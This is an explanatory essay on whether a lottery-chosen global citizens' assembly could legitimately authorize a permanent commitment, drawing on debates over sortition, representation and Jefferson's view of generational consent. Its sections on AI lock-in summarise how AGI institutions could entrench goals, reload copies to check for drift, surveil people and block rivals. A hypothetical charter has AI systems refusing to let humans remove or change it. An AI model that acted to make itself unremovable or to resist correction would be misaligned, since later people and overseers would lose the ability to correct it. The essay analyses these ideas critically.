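# Whether global citizens' assemblies could authorize permanent commitments

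## What a citizens' assembly is, and what authorizing a permanent commitment means

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who study a public question, discuss it and agree on recommendations. Governments have mostly used assemblies for questions that elected politicians struggled to settle, such as electoral reform in Canada and abortion in Ireland. A Global Assembly of a hundred people met in 2021 to discuss climate change, and some scholars now propose a worldwide assembly on artificial intelligence. Some decisions about AI may be impossible to undo, so the authority of such an assembly is harder to establish than that of a provincial assembly on voting systems. A few hundred people would have to validly authorize something that nobody could later change.

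Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery instead of by election or appointment. A mini-public is any small group that deliberates on a public question and is chosen at least partly by lottery. Twelve political scientists who thought people were using the term too loosely set two requirements for a mini-public in *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019). Its members must be as representative of the population as possible, and they must reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly.

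The citizens' assembly takes the most meeting time of any mini-public. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), Česnulaitytė put the average assembly at 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings over about eleven months. The deliberative poll, which Chwalisz traces to James Fishkin at Stanford University in 1988, is larger and much quicker, averaging 226 people and 1.6 days. Organisers survey the members before and after they deliberate, and the members need not agree on a text. Somebody else must then turn the resulting distribution of opinions into a lasting rule, whereas an assembly can hand over wording that its members have voted on.

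Counts of citizens' assemblies vary widely with the definition. Česnulaitytė found that only six of 289 cases were citizens' assemblies in the strict sense. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, also includes citizens' juries, panels and councils, and shows 733 cases up to October 2023. Most of those were smaller, shorter meetings, often on matters such as town planning or infrastructure, so the large total is weak evidence about decisions of constitutional importance.

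### How an assembly runs

Organisers begin by posting invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population. People willing to serve put their names forward. The government of British Columbia sent 23,034 letters for its 2004 assembly. About 7 percent of recipients, 1,715 people, volunteered, and 158 of them won seats in the final draw.

That second draw is usually a stratified selection, a lottery that must fill set shares of seats for each trait. If a fifth of adults are over 65, a fifth of the seats go to people over 65, and the lottery has to meet similar quotas for sex, region and other traits at the same time. The aim is descriptive representation, in which the group stands for the population by resembling it. France's climate convention of 2019–2020 balanced its 150 members on six traits, including education and type of location. But organisers choose the traits,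 and an assembly can match the population on all of them and still differ from it on one that nobody measured, such as trust in government.

In the learning phase that follows, experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue present to the members and answer questions. The members can often ask for further witnesses, and an advisory group may prepare the briefing material. The members then deliberate, mostly in small groups with a trained facilitator; Farrell and colleagues suggest seven or eight people to a table. Finally, the members vote on recommendations, most often by majority, and publish a report, often with a minority report. They sometimes have the secretariat draft the main report instead of writing it themselves.

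Much of the power lies with whoever commissions and staffs the assembly. They have agenda control, meaning they can shape the question, the evidence, the options and the wording of the result. Farrell and colleagues therefore want assemblies to be at arm's length from the governments that sponsor them, with clear rules, set at the design stage, on what will happen to the recommendations.

### Levels of authority

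Most assemblies only advise. In the process the OECD recommends, the public authority gives a reasoned response to each recommendation and may reject it. The familiar danger is that the sponsor adopts only the recommendations it likes.

An assembly can also propose something for ratification, which means another body or a popular vote must approve it before it has force. British Columbia held a referendum on the voting system its assembly proposed, and Ireland's government held one on the constitution's abortion clause after its assembly reported. In such cases the voters authorize the change, and the assembly supplies a text and the reasons for it.

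Some scholars would go further and let an assembly make binding decisions. Farrell and colleagues report no consensus on this. One camp wants recommendations to stay advisory, another would make them binding when a large enough share of the members agrees, and a third would fill a whole chamber of parliament by lottery. A binding decision changes the law, but a later parliament or assembly can reverse it.

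If an assembly could authorize a permanent commitment, its decision would take effect and nobody would have the power to reverse it later. None of the twelve models that Česnulaitytė describes has this authority. They produce recommendations, reports, votes on proposals, survey results and, for Spain's City Observatory, decisions about which citizens' proposals to suggest for a referendum. Any case for permanent authority therefore has to extrapolate from bodies with much less authority.

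More authority would also change the assembly itself. According to Chwalisz, the commitment of public decision makers is one of the main reasons people accept invitations and stay to the end. A more powerful assembly might therefore recruit better, but interest groups would also have more reason to try to capture it.

### Degrees of permanence

A later majority can repeal an ordinary law. An entrenched rule is harder to change. An amendment to the United States Constitution, for instance, needs the approval of three quarters of the states. An unamendable clause forbids amendment altogether, as Germany's Basic Law does for its protection of human dignity. Even that clause depends on living people, because judges have to enforce it, officials have to obey the judges, and Germans could adopt a new constitution.

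A practically irreversible fact needs no legal text. A species that people have hunted to extinction stays extinct however a parliament votes.

How permanent a decision is in law can therefore differ from how permanent it is in practice. A bare majority can pass an ordinary statute that licenses something physically irreversible, and a revolution can abolish a clause that its drafters called eternal. "Permanent commitment" here means a decision that later people cannot reverse, or would find prohibitively difficult to reverse, whatever its legal form.

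### How AI could make a rule permanent

Rules on paper have always needed people to keep enforcing them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would remove that need. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but does not predict that anyone will. The result is usually called lock-in, a state in which values or institutions persist for a very long time because nothing can dislodge them. Unlike a permanent commitment, which by definition someone must decide to make, lock-in can also come about without a decision.

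The argument starts from the reasons regimes have fallen: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion, often with help from soldiers the regime relied on. It then goes through what an institution would need to escape them.

The institution must first preserve its goals exactly. Written documents do this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote an old text what they would have thought about a new case. An AI system could hold a detailed understanding of a goal and answer such questions indefinitely. Keeping several copies protects the data from corruption. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added. A fire or an earthquake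 could destroy neighbouring copies together, so the institution would scatter them around the world.

Lock-in also needs AI systems that pursue the stored goal. The three authors acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the systems need not be smarter than humans and their goals need only be close enough to the intended ones. They add that the systems need not outperform badly controlled rivals, since a dominant institution could ban those rivals. This last point assumes that the dominant institution already exists.

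Goals may also drift, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning. An institution could respond by starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard case arose, or by giving several copies the evidence in different orders and comparing their judgments. If it feared drift enough, it could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that even incoherent values might survive this way, but they note that these techniques work against every kind of change, including change that comes from reflection and better information.

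The last requirement is that the institution be able to defend itself. If it had uncontested military and economic power, aligned AI systems could do every job its survival depends on, so a strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten it. It could also have an AI system watch every person if necessary. The paper's main exception is an encounter with an alien civilization.

They call the steps about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure of those about alignment and drift. The most demanding condition may be political. Their conclusion holds if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agrees to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. A global assembly could matter to that agreement by providing a mandate that the powers would claim to be carrying out.

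In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument as a procedure for enforcing a constitution. A dominant power would align an AGI with the text, give it the means of enforcement, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had stayed faithful. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the American Constitution means. He adds that two countries could bind each other by a treaty of the same kind if each could verify what the other's military and police systems would obey.

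In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He doubts that any power with stable values would come to impose them everywhere. The only scenario he finds even remotely sufficient is one in which a single AI system rapidly outgrows all its rivals, and he is sceptical of it. He adds that competition from alien civilizations would end any such monopoly in roughly a billion years. His doubt about a takeover is a reason not to treat lock-in as likely, although lock-in by treaty would not need a single victor. The point about aliens makes little difference to authorization, because a rule that holds for three hundred years already binds about a dozen generations who had no part in making it.

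A commitment could also become permanent gradually. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. In another of his examples, the whole world first commits only to some minimal moral norms, which lead to a more thorough lock-in. If he is right, people could vote for something that looks revocable and later find out that it was not.

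### A charter for AI systems

Suppose that a global assembly of a thousand people approves a charter of things that AI systems may never do, such as help build a weapon capable of killing millions or command armed forces. Developers build the charter into every advanced system. The systems obey it, refuse to help anyone remove it, and stop attempts to build systems without it. Thirty years later, most of the world wants to change a clause but cannot.

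No permanent commitment authorized by a global citizens' assembly exists. The political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that a small internal team at Anthropic wrote the "constitution" for the company's model Claude. Anthropic can revise that document, and no court could enforce the global AI constitution that Landemore proposes.

There is a serious case for the charter, because some catastrophes must not happen even once, and a ban that any later government could lift might fail when it was needed. But a clause can also be wrong. For example, the ban on commanding armed forces might leave people defenceless against somebody whose AI systems had escaped the charter. A different design would let a worldwide vote amend the text while the AI systems blocked every other route to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this kind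 of stability, which leaves a few endorsed sources of change open, is plausibly good. Such a provision would make the charter an entrenched rule, and the assembly would need a much smaller mandate.

### Having a mandate and being believed to have one

Authorization gives someone the right to decide for others, who then have a duty to comply. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people believe a decision-maker has that right. The legal scholars Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier write that a constitution needs legitimacy "both in perception and reality", and an assembly could have either without the other. People might widely accept an assembly whose sponsor had hidden the best evidence, or be hostile to one that was run scrupulously.

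DemocracyNext cites a 2021 survey in which majorities of 55 to 71 percent in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom thought that governments should be obliged to carry out assemblies' recommendations. This is good evidence that a binding assembly would have support in those four countries. But the respondents could not answer for people elsewhere or people not yet born, and the claim that those people have a duty to comply would need a separate argument.

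Later approval may not show that the original decision was justified either. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced AI could design their populations, human or artificial, to endorse the regime. The charter raises a milder form of the same problem. If people learn about the world largely from AI systems that the charter governs, the charter itself may have caused their contentment with it a century later.

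Four tests help in judging whether the assembly really authorized the charter:

1. Who was represented? A thousand people might resemble the world's adults in age, sex and region. Children and future people have no seats, although the charter would bind them longest.
2. Who controlled the process? If AI companies or governments chose the question and drafted the clauses, the members may have approved a decision that others had already made.
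3. Why must outsiders comply? Somebody who received no invitation, never consented and disagrees with a clause is owed a reason why the members' vote binds them.
4. Who can correct a mistake? A parliament can ignore a bad recommendation, and the required majority can amend a bad entrenched rule. Under the charter as first described, nobody can.

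## Arguments on whether a random sample can bind people who were not selected

A charter for AI systems would bind people who were never invited to the assembly that approved it. According to Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011), a law binds you if it applies to you and you must obey it. This "must" is usually both physical and moral, since officials can punish you for disobeying and you have a duty to obey laws made by a legitimate authority. AI systems built around the charter could supply the physical compulsion by themselves, but the moral duty would need another source.

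Some theorists, often called lottocrats, think a lottery can create that duty. A lottocracy is a system in which randomly chosen people make the laws. Lottocrats appeal to the fairness of the draw, the members' resemblance to everyone else, and the quality of the members' informed opinions. They often make these appeals together, but each rests on different premises and fails for a different reason.

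### An equal chance of selection as an equal share of power

Landemore, in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, a summary of her 2026 book *Politics Without Politicians*, describes the principle of selection as "one person, one lottery ticket" in place of "one person, one vote". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Political equality requires that everyone have an equal share of political power.
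2. In a large society, only a few people can sit in the body that decides.
3. A fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat.
4. An equal chance of a seat amounts to an equal share of power.

If all four hold, people who are not selected have no grounds to complain of inequality, and they have as much reason to comply as voters who lose an election.

Landemore supports the argument by comparing lotteries with elections, which she says favour the wealthy, the well connected and the arrogant, and leave out "the shy", her term for everyone whom the contest puts off. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) likewise counts random selection as more inclusive because a person's chance of serving does not depend on money or social standing.

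In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing an elected parliament with twenty lottery-chosen legislatures of 450 members, each dealing with one issue such as health care or trade, according to Greene's (2026) review of the book. He estimates that a person would have a roughly 12 percent chance of serving in a lottocratic institution over a lifetime, and thinks this is a more meaningful opportunity than the minute chance of swinging an election. The twenty legislatures alone could not produce such odds in a large country. If all 9,000 seats changed hands every year for sixty years, 540,000 people would serve, or about 0.2 percent of 250 million adults. The 12 percent must therefore include many other lottery-chosen bodies, presumably local ones.

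Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati reject the fourth premise in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). As Pénigaud de Mourgues reports their view, a lottery equalises only the chance of exercising "unilateral power over others". Political equals exercise power together. Voters do this by choosing between parties and programmes, and their choice limits what the winners can do until the next election. If a country picked one adult by lottery to rule for life, everyone would have had the same chance of ruling, but nobody would call the citizens political equals.

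A lottocrat can answer that a single ballot is worth very little too. On a crude count this is right, and it holds even at world scale. With 100 seats and 8.2 billion people, the chance of a seat is about one in 82 million. Each member then holds a hundredth of the assembly's votes, so the expected share per person is

$$\frac{100}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{8.2\ \text{billion}},$$

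exactly what one ballot would carry in a worldwide vote. The size of the assembly cancels out. A thousand seats would multiply everyone's chance by ten and divide the weight of each seat by ten. But the power ends up in very different places. After a worldwide vote everyone has used a tiny share, while after the lottery a hundred people have used all of it.

Taking turns can reduce the inequality between people who are selected and people who are not. Aristotle described ruling and being ruled in turn as a mark of democratic freedom, and Athens came fairly close to it. Its council of 500 changed every year, and no citizen could serve more than twice. Athens also had a legislative assembly that any adult male citizen could attend, so a man who lost the draw for the council could still vote there.

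Rotation on a world scale would require an impractically large number of assemblies. To give 12 percent of 8.2 billion people a turn within sixty years, organisers would have to hold about 164,000 hundred-member assemblies a year, or some 450 a day. With a thousand members in each, they would still have to hold about 45 a day. Rotation could still have some value for people who never get a turn, because a later assembly with other members may reopen the question. This is the one benefit of rotation that remains in a large population, but a permanent commitment removes it, because later assemblies could meet on other subjects but could not change the charter.

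The comparison with elections is also weaker here, because there is no worldwide election for the lottery to replace. The realistic alternatives to a global assembly are bargains between governments and documents that companies write for themselves, and a draw open to everyone looks fair compared with those. But a procedure can be fairer than its alternatives without giving anyone a duty to comply. An equal chance of selection is a good response to the suspicion that the draw was rigged, but it doesn't explain why a hundred strangers may decide for people who were not selected. To justify that, lottocrats usually point to the kind of people the draw produces.

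### Likeness as representation

If a random sample is good enough, its members will hold the same mix of interests and values as the population. The members who share my interests and values will decide more or less as I would, so I can accept their decision as mine without needing to supervise them or threaten to remove them. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, calls this the mirror claim. She connects it with the selection model of representation in political science, in which people choose representatives who already share their aims and who therefore serve them by following their own convictions.

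Lafont accepts part of this argument. Assembly members are ordinary people like the rest of us, with no seat to defend and probably no hidden agenda, which is a reason to think they are honestly looking for a good answer. But the argument works only if they also share each outsider's values and aims, which is impossible in a divided population. The more accurately the sample reflects the disagreement outside, the more its members disagree with one another. Lafont points out that somebody who trusts Oxfam on poverty relief cannot also trust the opposite recommendations of the Chamber of Commerce. An accurate sample includes people with both outlooks, but the assembly will adopt only one of them.

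Suppose an assembly votes 65 to 35 to forbid AI systems from ever commanding armed forces. A woman in a small country with a powerful neighbour thinks such systems are her country's only possible defence. Members like her heard the same evidence as everyone else and were outvoted. Their presence may reassure her that somebody argued her case, but it gives her no reason to regard the result as her own.

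A person who was not selected for the assembly could also lose a worldwide vote, so the objection to binding her cannot rest on losing alone. It also concerns whether she can hold the decision-makers accountable afterwards. *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by Hanna Pitkin, the standard philosophical work on the subject, distinguishes resembling people from acting on their behalf and examines what authorization and accountability each contribute. Pitkin argues that resemblance cannot support accountability, because people answer for what they have done, not for what they are. Voters authorize elected politicians beforehand and can judge them at a later election, whereas assembly members are chosen by lot and return to private life without facing a vote.

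Guerrero replies that decision-makers are politically accountable if others can remove them, and morally accountable if they owe others a justification. He thinks moral accountability is the valuable kind and that members chosen by lottery can have it just as well. Greene answers that the prospect of removal is often what makes politicians justify themselves, so separating the two kinds hides part of their value. She also observes that a lottocracy has no obvious outlet for mass movements, because such movements would have no party to build and no government to vote out.

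Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two of France's national citizens' assemblies, offers another defense of lottery-chosen bodies. He thinks critics ignore how members hold one another to account in discussion. He also doubts that any lottocrat believes likeness confers authority, since nobody would say "You must obey me, because I am like you". In his view, an assembly with no other claim to govern could get its authority only from the public's consent, and it would have to keep explaining itself to win that consent. This seems a fair account of how a standing assembly might behave, but members have a reason to keep explaining themselves because the public can withdraw its consent, and withdrawal would change nothing once a permanent commitment was in force.

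Guerrero also offers an analogy that does not depend on likeness. After a plane crash, the few unhurt survivors ought to take responsibility for the rest and use their judgment on everyone's behalf, even though nobody chose them. Most people would agree. But this is guardianship in an emergency, and it ends when the injured recover and can speak for themselves. It allows the unhurt survivors to ration water but not to decide how the others will live after the rescue.

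### What the public would think if it were informed

James Fishkin makes a more careful claim, based on the before-and-after surveys in his deliberative polls. At the start, a random sample's opinions match those of the public. If information and discussion then change the members' minds, the same conditions would presumably have changed the public's mind in the same way. The final survey therefore estimates what everyone would think after similar study. Sampling error aside, the inference is reasonable, and Lafont grants it for the sake of argument.

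Lafont objects to treating the estimate drawn from a random sample as a decision. Deliberation is meant to leave the members with different opinions from everybody else, so by the time they vote they no longer mirror the public. The political theorist John Parkinson, whom she cites, thinks they have become more like experts. Lafont calls it usurpation if they then claim to speak with the people's voice, and thinks this is harder to detect than usurpation by a politician because the members really did resemble everyone else at the beginning. Fishkin himself, in a line Lafont uses as her epigraph, distinguishes a sample of several hundred speaking for a nation from the citizenry speaking for itself.

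Medicine has a similar distinction. A surgeon may be quite sure that a patient would agree to an operation if she understood the scans. That belief may justify operating if the patient is unconscious and in danger, but if she is awake, the surgeon has to explain the scans and ask her.

Lafont poses a dilemma for anyone who wants an assembly to bind people who were not selected. If the assembly's authority comes from the quality of its decisions, it is hard to see why its members should mirror the population at all. A panel of experts might decide better, as might one that included some foreigners or excluded anyone likely to be biased. The same reasoning would count against letting the uninformed public vote in elections. If the authority comes instead from the members' resemblance to the population, every change of mind during the meetings weakens it.

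Pénigaud de Mourgues denies that reflecting the range of public opinion conflicts with selecting the best of it. Elected parliaments also claim to do both, and Lafont's own preferred uses for assemblies rely on both. He is right about assemblies that only give advice, because an adviser can be useful by being somewhat like the people it advises and somewhat better informed. Lafont's dilemma remains a difficulty for a randomly selected assembly that claims a right to be obeyed, because such an assembly, unlike a parliament, has not been elected.

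Fishkin replied to Lafont that deliberation by the whole public would be best, but that where this is unrealistic, the second-best course is to connect a deliberating sample directly to government. Lafont answers that a second-best course should at least lead towards the same goal, and that people do not move closer to governing themselves by following what a few others have decided. She tests this on a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A country's mild sentencing laws work well, but then someone who received a light sentence commits a terrible crime, and politicians stir up demands for harsher punishment, perhaps even for executions. Pettit would protect the policy by giving it to a commission that includes a representative sample of the people. Lafont notes that the same campaign for executions would probably fail in Europe, where most people long ago decided against the death penalty.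 She argues that a policy based on what a few hundred people learned stays exposed to backlash until the rest of the public has learned it too.

A permanent commitment would not be exposed in that way, but her objection to it would be stronger, because the policy would survive even if the public never came to agree with it. The informed-opinion argument also depends on when the poll was held. A deliberative poll estimates what people would think given the evidence available at the time, so if new evidence changes what informed people think, the old result no longer estimates informed opinion.

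### Blind deference and trusted advisers

Lafont's best-known objection, from her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, is that binding assemblies require blind deference from people who were not selected. In her reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont defines blind deference narrowly. You defer blindly if you have no reason to expect the other person's decision to match the one you would make after thinking the matter through with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

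Deference is blind when a person has no good reason to expect decisions she would agree with. Somebody who knows nothing about trade law can follow the advice of a union without deferring blindly, because sharing the union's aims gives her such a reason. But if she follows a body because she thinks it is cleverer than she is, her deference is still blind, since its decisions may go against everything she values.

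The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012 that assemblies could serve as trusted advisers. As Lafont describes the proposal, people who lack the time or interest to study an issue could follow an assembly's recommendation, for instance when they vote in a referendum. Voters would keep the decision and could ignore the advice, but Lafont still objects. Unless the assembly was unanimous, she says, outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does. The practice could also mislead everyone about public opinion. If passive voters followed the assembly without looking at its reasons, a measure with 65 percent support might pass with 80 percent of the vote, and its opponents would seem far more isolated than they were.

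The first part of this argument looks too strong. If 65 in every 100 members of a good sample favour a clause after careful study, an outsider who has no idea which side she would take has a 65 percent chance of siding with the majority. That gives her some reason to expect to agree, which is enough by Lafont's definition. Goodin put to Lafont the related case of a citizen who accepts a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that this citizen would not be deferring blindly.

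But she adds that people care less about how often they win than about what they stand to lose. Someone who loses a vote on an ordinary law can expect to win on other questions, but a permanent charter would bring no later votes on the same question to make up for a loss. The 65 percent figure is also no use to people who already know they are in the minority, like the woman with the powerful neighbour, and these are the people the assembly most needs to give a reason to.

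Goodin's other case is a citizen who follows majorities because they are likely to be correct. Lafont thinks this is still blind deference. An assembly might permit the gene editing of human embryos because it considers the technique harmless, because it thinks the benefits outweigh real risks, or because its members accept utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Each reason commits anyone who accepts it to different conclusions about other questions, so a person who knows only the verdict cannot fit it into her other beliefs. "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own," Lafont writes. An assembly that publishes its reasons partly answers this objection, although a majority often contains people who voted the same way for incompatible reasons.

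Jane Mansbridge, another political scientist, argued in the same exchange that deference is not blind if people authorized the body and can revoke its authority. Lafont objects that, by that standard, citizens who handed all decisions to a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. A permanent commitment fails both tests, since even Mansbridge's defence depends on a power to revoke that nobody would have.

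Other defences of binding assemblies also depend on later correction. *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before …*, an essay in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, identifies a second worry in Lafont's work besides deference, that people become alienated as laws drift away from what they think. It argues that a gradual change to a mixture of lottery and democratic institutions would largely remove both worries. But a society that changes gradually can stop if a step goes badly, which it cannot do when a decision takes permanent effect at once.

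Lafont's theory also relies on decisions being open to correction. She defends constitutional courts, which overrule majorities, by arguing that the losing side receives reasons and can use them to reopen the debate. People who lost the vote on the charter would receive the assembly's reasons and could show that those reasons were bad, but the clause would stay in force.

Landemore's most recent answer to such critics is that she does not want to abolish voting. People would no longer elect representatives, but they could still vote on issues. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a hostile review of *Politics Without Politicians*, quotes the book's three options for an assembly's recommendations, which could enter the legislative process, go to a referendum, or be enacted directly as law. The review concludes that her plan would take power from ordinary people as surely as from politicians.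 This criticism seems unfair to the referendum option, in which every voter keeps a say over the result. It is stronger against direct enactment, the only option in which the sample itself binds anybody.

In practice, the two camps are closer than their book titles suggest. Pénigaud de Mourgues notes that Lafont and Urbinati ultimately endorse a scheme in which citizens propose measures, an assembly chosen by lottery selects and amends them, and the citizens vote on the result. The assembly would have considerable power over what appeared on the ballot, but the duty to obey would come from the vote.

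### Juries and delegation by law

Defenders of assemblies often point out that strangers chosen by lottery already bind people. A jury can send someone to prison for life, even though the defendant had no say in choosing it beyond perhaps objecting to some of its members. Landemore compares serving in an assembly to jury duty "on steroids".

The defendant's duty to accept the verdict, though, comes from the law that created juries rather than from the random draw. The legislature decided which question juries answer and left the sentence, in most cases, to a judge. Higher courts can correct many of a jury's errors, and the legislature can change the system or abolish it. A jury's authority is therefore delegated, and it covers one case at a time. Juries are also not meant to mirror the population in the way that assemblies are. As Lafont notes, courts remove people who are likely to be biased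 about the case, because they want an impartial verdict more than a faithful cross-section.

A parliament could make a national assembly's decisions binding by delegating power to it, without arguing that its members resemble the population or that everyone had an equal chance of selection. For example, it could pass an act saying that whatever the assembly decides about the electoral system shall become law. People who were not selected would have the same duty to comply as with any other act, and anyone who disliked the result could campaign for repeal. This is the most secure way for a random sample to bind everyone else, but a parliament cannot delegate a power it does not have. If its successors can repeal its acts, it cannot authorize an assembly to make unrepealable ones. Whether any living group could have such a power is a separate question.

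Juries might work across borders. *Deliberation and Global Criminal Justice* (2011) proposes that lay juries sit in the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It argues that juries would increase public trust and make the procedure fairer. The jurors would come from many countries and might convict a person from none of them. Like any other jury, they would still derive their authority from others, in this case the states that set up the court by treaty. Those states can leave the court, as Burundi and the Philippines have done.

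### Who the global people are

No legislature stands above the world's states, so nobody can delegate power to a global assembly the way a parliament delegates it to a jury. The nearest substitute is a treaty, and states have already given away a good deal of power by treaty. Members of the United Nations, for example, agree in its Charter to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. They could in principle agree to carry out those of a citizens' assembly.

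The authority would then pass from people to their governments, from the governments to a treaty, and from the treaty to the assembly. The first step is weak wherever nobody elected the government that signs. The authority also covers only the states that sign, since under international law a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. With a charter for AI systems, refusing to sign might make little practical difference. If all the leading developers built the charter into their products, people in the states that refused would still have to live with it, without even the indirect consent that a treaty provides.

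Asking governments for consent is also hard to reconcile with the main argument for having a global assembly. Vlerick's *Towards Global Cooperation* builds on a 2011 proposal by John Dryzek, André Bächtiger and Karolina Milewicz for a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly as an alternative to an elected world parliament. Vlerick thinks international negotiation fails because elected leaders fear the next election and autocrats fear being overthrown, so both protect their country's short-term interests. He compares them to ten shepherds who share a pasture. Each shepherd keeps the whole profit from an extra sheep but bears only a tenth of the damage to the grass, so the flock grows until the pasture is ruined. Citizens chosen by lottery have no office to protect and only a weak connection to their governments. Vlerick also says there is evidence that deliberating citizens often take a long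 view.

If he is right, a treaty giving the assembly binding power would need the signatures of the governments whose short-sightedness the assembly was meant to overcome. Vlerick avoids this difficulty by keeping the assembly advisory. It would sit within the United Nations, and as its reputation grew, states would come under pressure to follow its recommendations. Another advantage he reports also depends on the assembly being advisory. Undemocratic states might accept it because they would not have to hold elections for it, and states protective of their sovereignty might accept it because it would seem less of a rival to their parliaments than an elected body would. Both kinds of state would be less willing to accept an assembly with permanent authority. The 2011 proposal and Vlerick's defence of it are good arguments for listening to a global assembly, but neither is an argument that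 one could bind people against their will.

Another approach is to set states aside and ask who ought to have a say. Some theorists think history has already settled who belongs to the demos, the group entitled to decide together. They hold that a nation exists because of shared memories or a shared past, and that democracy concerns how it runs its affairs. On this view, there is no global people for a global assembly to represent. Goodin rejects this view because, if democratic principles did not apply to membership, nobody could have demanded the vote for women, workers or Black Americans on democratic grounds.

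Goodin prefers a broad form of the all-affected principle, in which everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda should be among those who make the decision. The principle has to cover possible decisions because otherwise the electorate would depend on the outcome, which nobody knows until the electorate has voted. Applied consistently, it gives everyone in the world a vote on everything. Goodin sees no harm in including people with nothing at stake, because if they vote purely on their interests, their votes are random and cancel out. He acknowledges that such a worldwide democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

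A rival that sounds narrower, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey a rule. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that it also crosses borders, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency, for piracy and for terrorism. Lafont thinks the two principles serve different purposes, because justice requires people to regulate their dealings with everyone they cannot avoid affecting, and democracy requires that those who live under the regulations be able to see themselves as their authors. The choice hardly matters for the AI charter, which would affect and subject nearly everyone, so on either principle the global people are all the people in the world.

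That gives a global assembly a constituency, but it also raises the hardest problem for its authority. Goodin's principle entitles each of those 8.2 billion people to take part in the decision, while the lottery gives each of them one chance in 82 million of doing so. A lottocrat might reply that the principle is about affected interests, and that a good sample includes every important interest even if it leaves out nearly every person. Goodin does allow others to speak for somebody's interests, as guardians do for children, and he considers this for future generations, who cannot vote. But he treats it as a fallback for people who cannot act for themselves, so it does not extend to living adults, who can say what they want.

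Organisers would also have to decide whether to sample individuals or peoples. If a lottery for 100 seats gave every person an equal chance, India and China would get about 35 seats between them, and a country of ten million would usually get none. The United Nations General Assembly, by contrast, gives every state one vote. Some supporters of global assemblies now doubt that the lottery should be the ideal. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* compares random selection with choosing people for their demographic variety, their range of viewpoints, how taking part would develop them, or how strongly the issue affects them. It recommends combining methods to suit the purpose, and works through the example of an assembly on genome editing. Combining methods may well produce better discussion, but it gives up the equal chance of selection, so such an assembly could not claim that its authority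 came from the fairness of the draw.

A worldwide vote on the assembly's text would come much closer to meeting Goodin's principle than the lottery does. The authority would then come from the voters, as in Ireland's referendum on abortion. Goodin thinks democratic principles favour more than a bare majority for large decisions such as constitutional amendments, and a charter for all advanced AI systems would presumably be a decision of that kind.

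A vote before the draw to accept whatever the assembly decides would give the lottery itself more authority. Greene draws from Plato's *Laws* the idea that rule by lot is legitimate when a particular community recognises it as an imperfect expression of its commitment to equality. The people of the world could in principle agree to such an assembly in advance, but they have never been asked, and even a unanimous agreement would come only from people alive at the time.

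## Arguments on whether any living group can make a decision permanent

The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written from Paris in September 1789 while the French were drafting a constitution, argues that even a unanimous generation has no right to make a permanent law. Jefferson remarked in it that nobody seemed to have asked whether one generation may bind another.

### Jefferson and Madison

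Jefferson starts from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but do not own it and may not ruin it. When a man dies, his land returns to society, and his children or creditors receive it only because society's laws give it to them. He therefore has no natural power to burden the land with debts after his death. A society has no more rights than its members have together, so it lacks that power too. The law can make an heir pay a dead man's debts, but no lawgiver has authority over two successive generations, which Jefferson compares to two independent nations.

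Jefferson then used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a law could last. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to the law would be gone, and he considered enforcing it "an act of force and not of right". People live longer today, so the term would probably be between thirty and forty years, but a permanent charter would outlast any such term.

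Jefferson argues that neither a nation's representatives nor the whole nation assembled in one place can bind its successors. If he is right, a citizens' assembly cannot bind them either, even if it is a perfect sample of the population. Defenders of sortition usually worry about how well the sample matches the population, but a closer match would not remove this limit.

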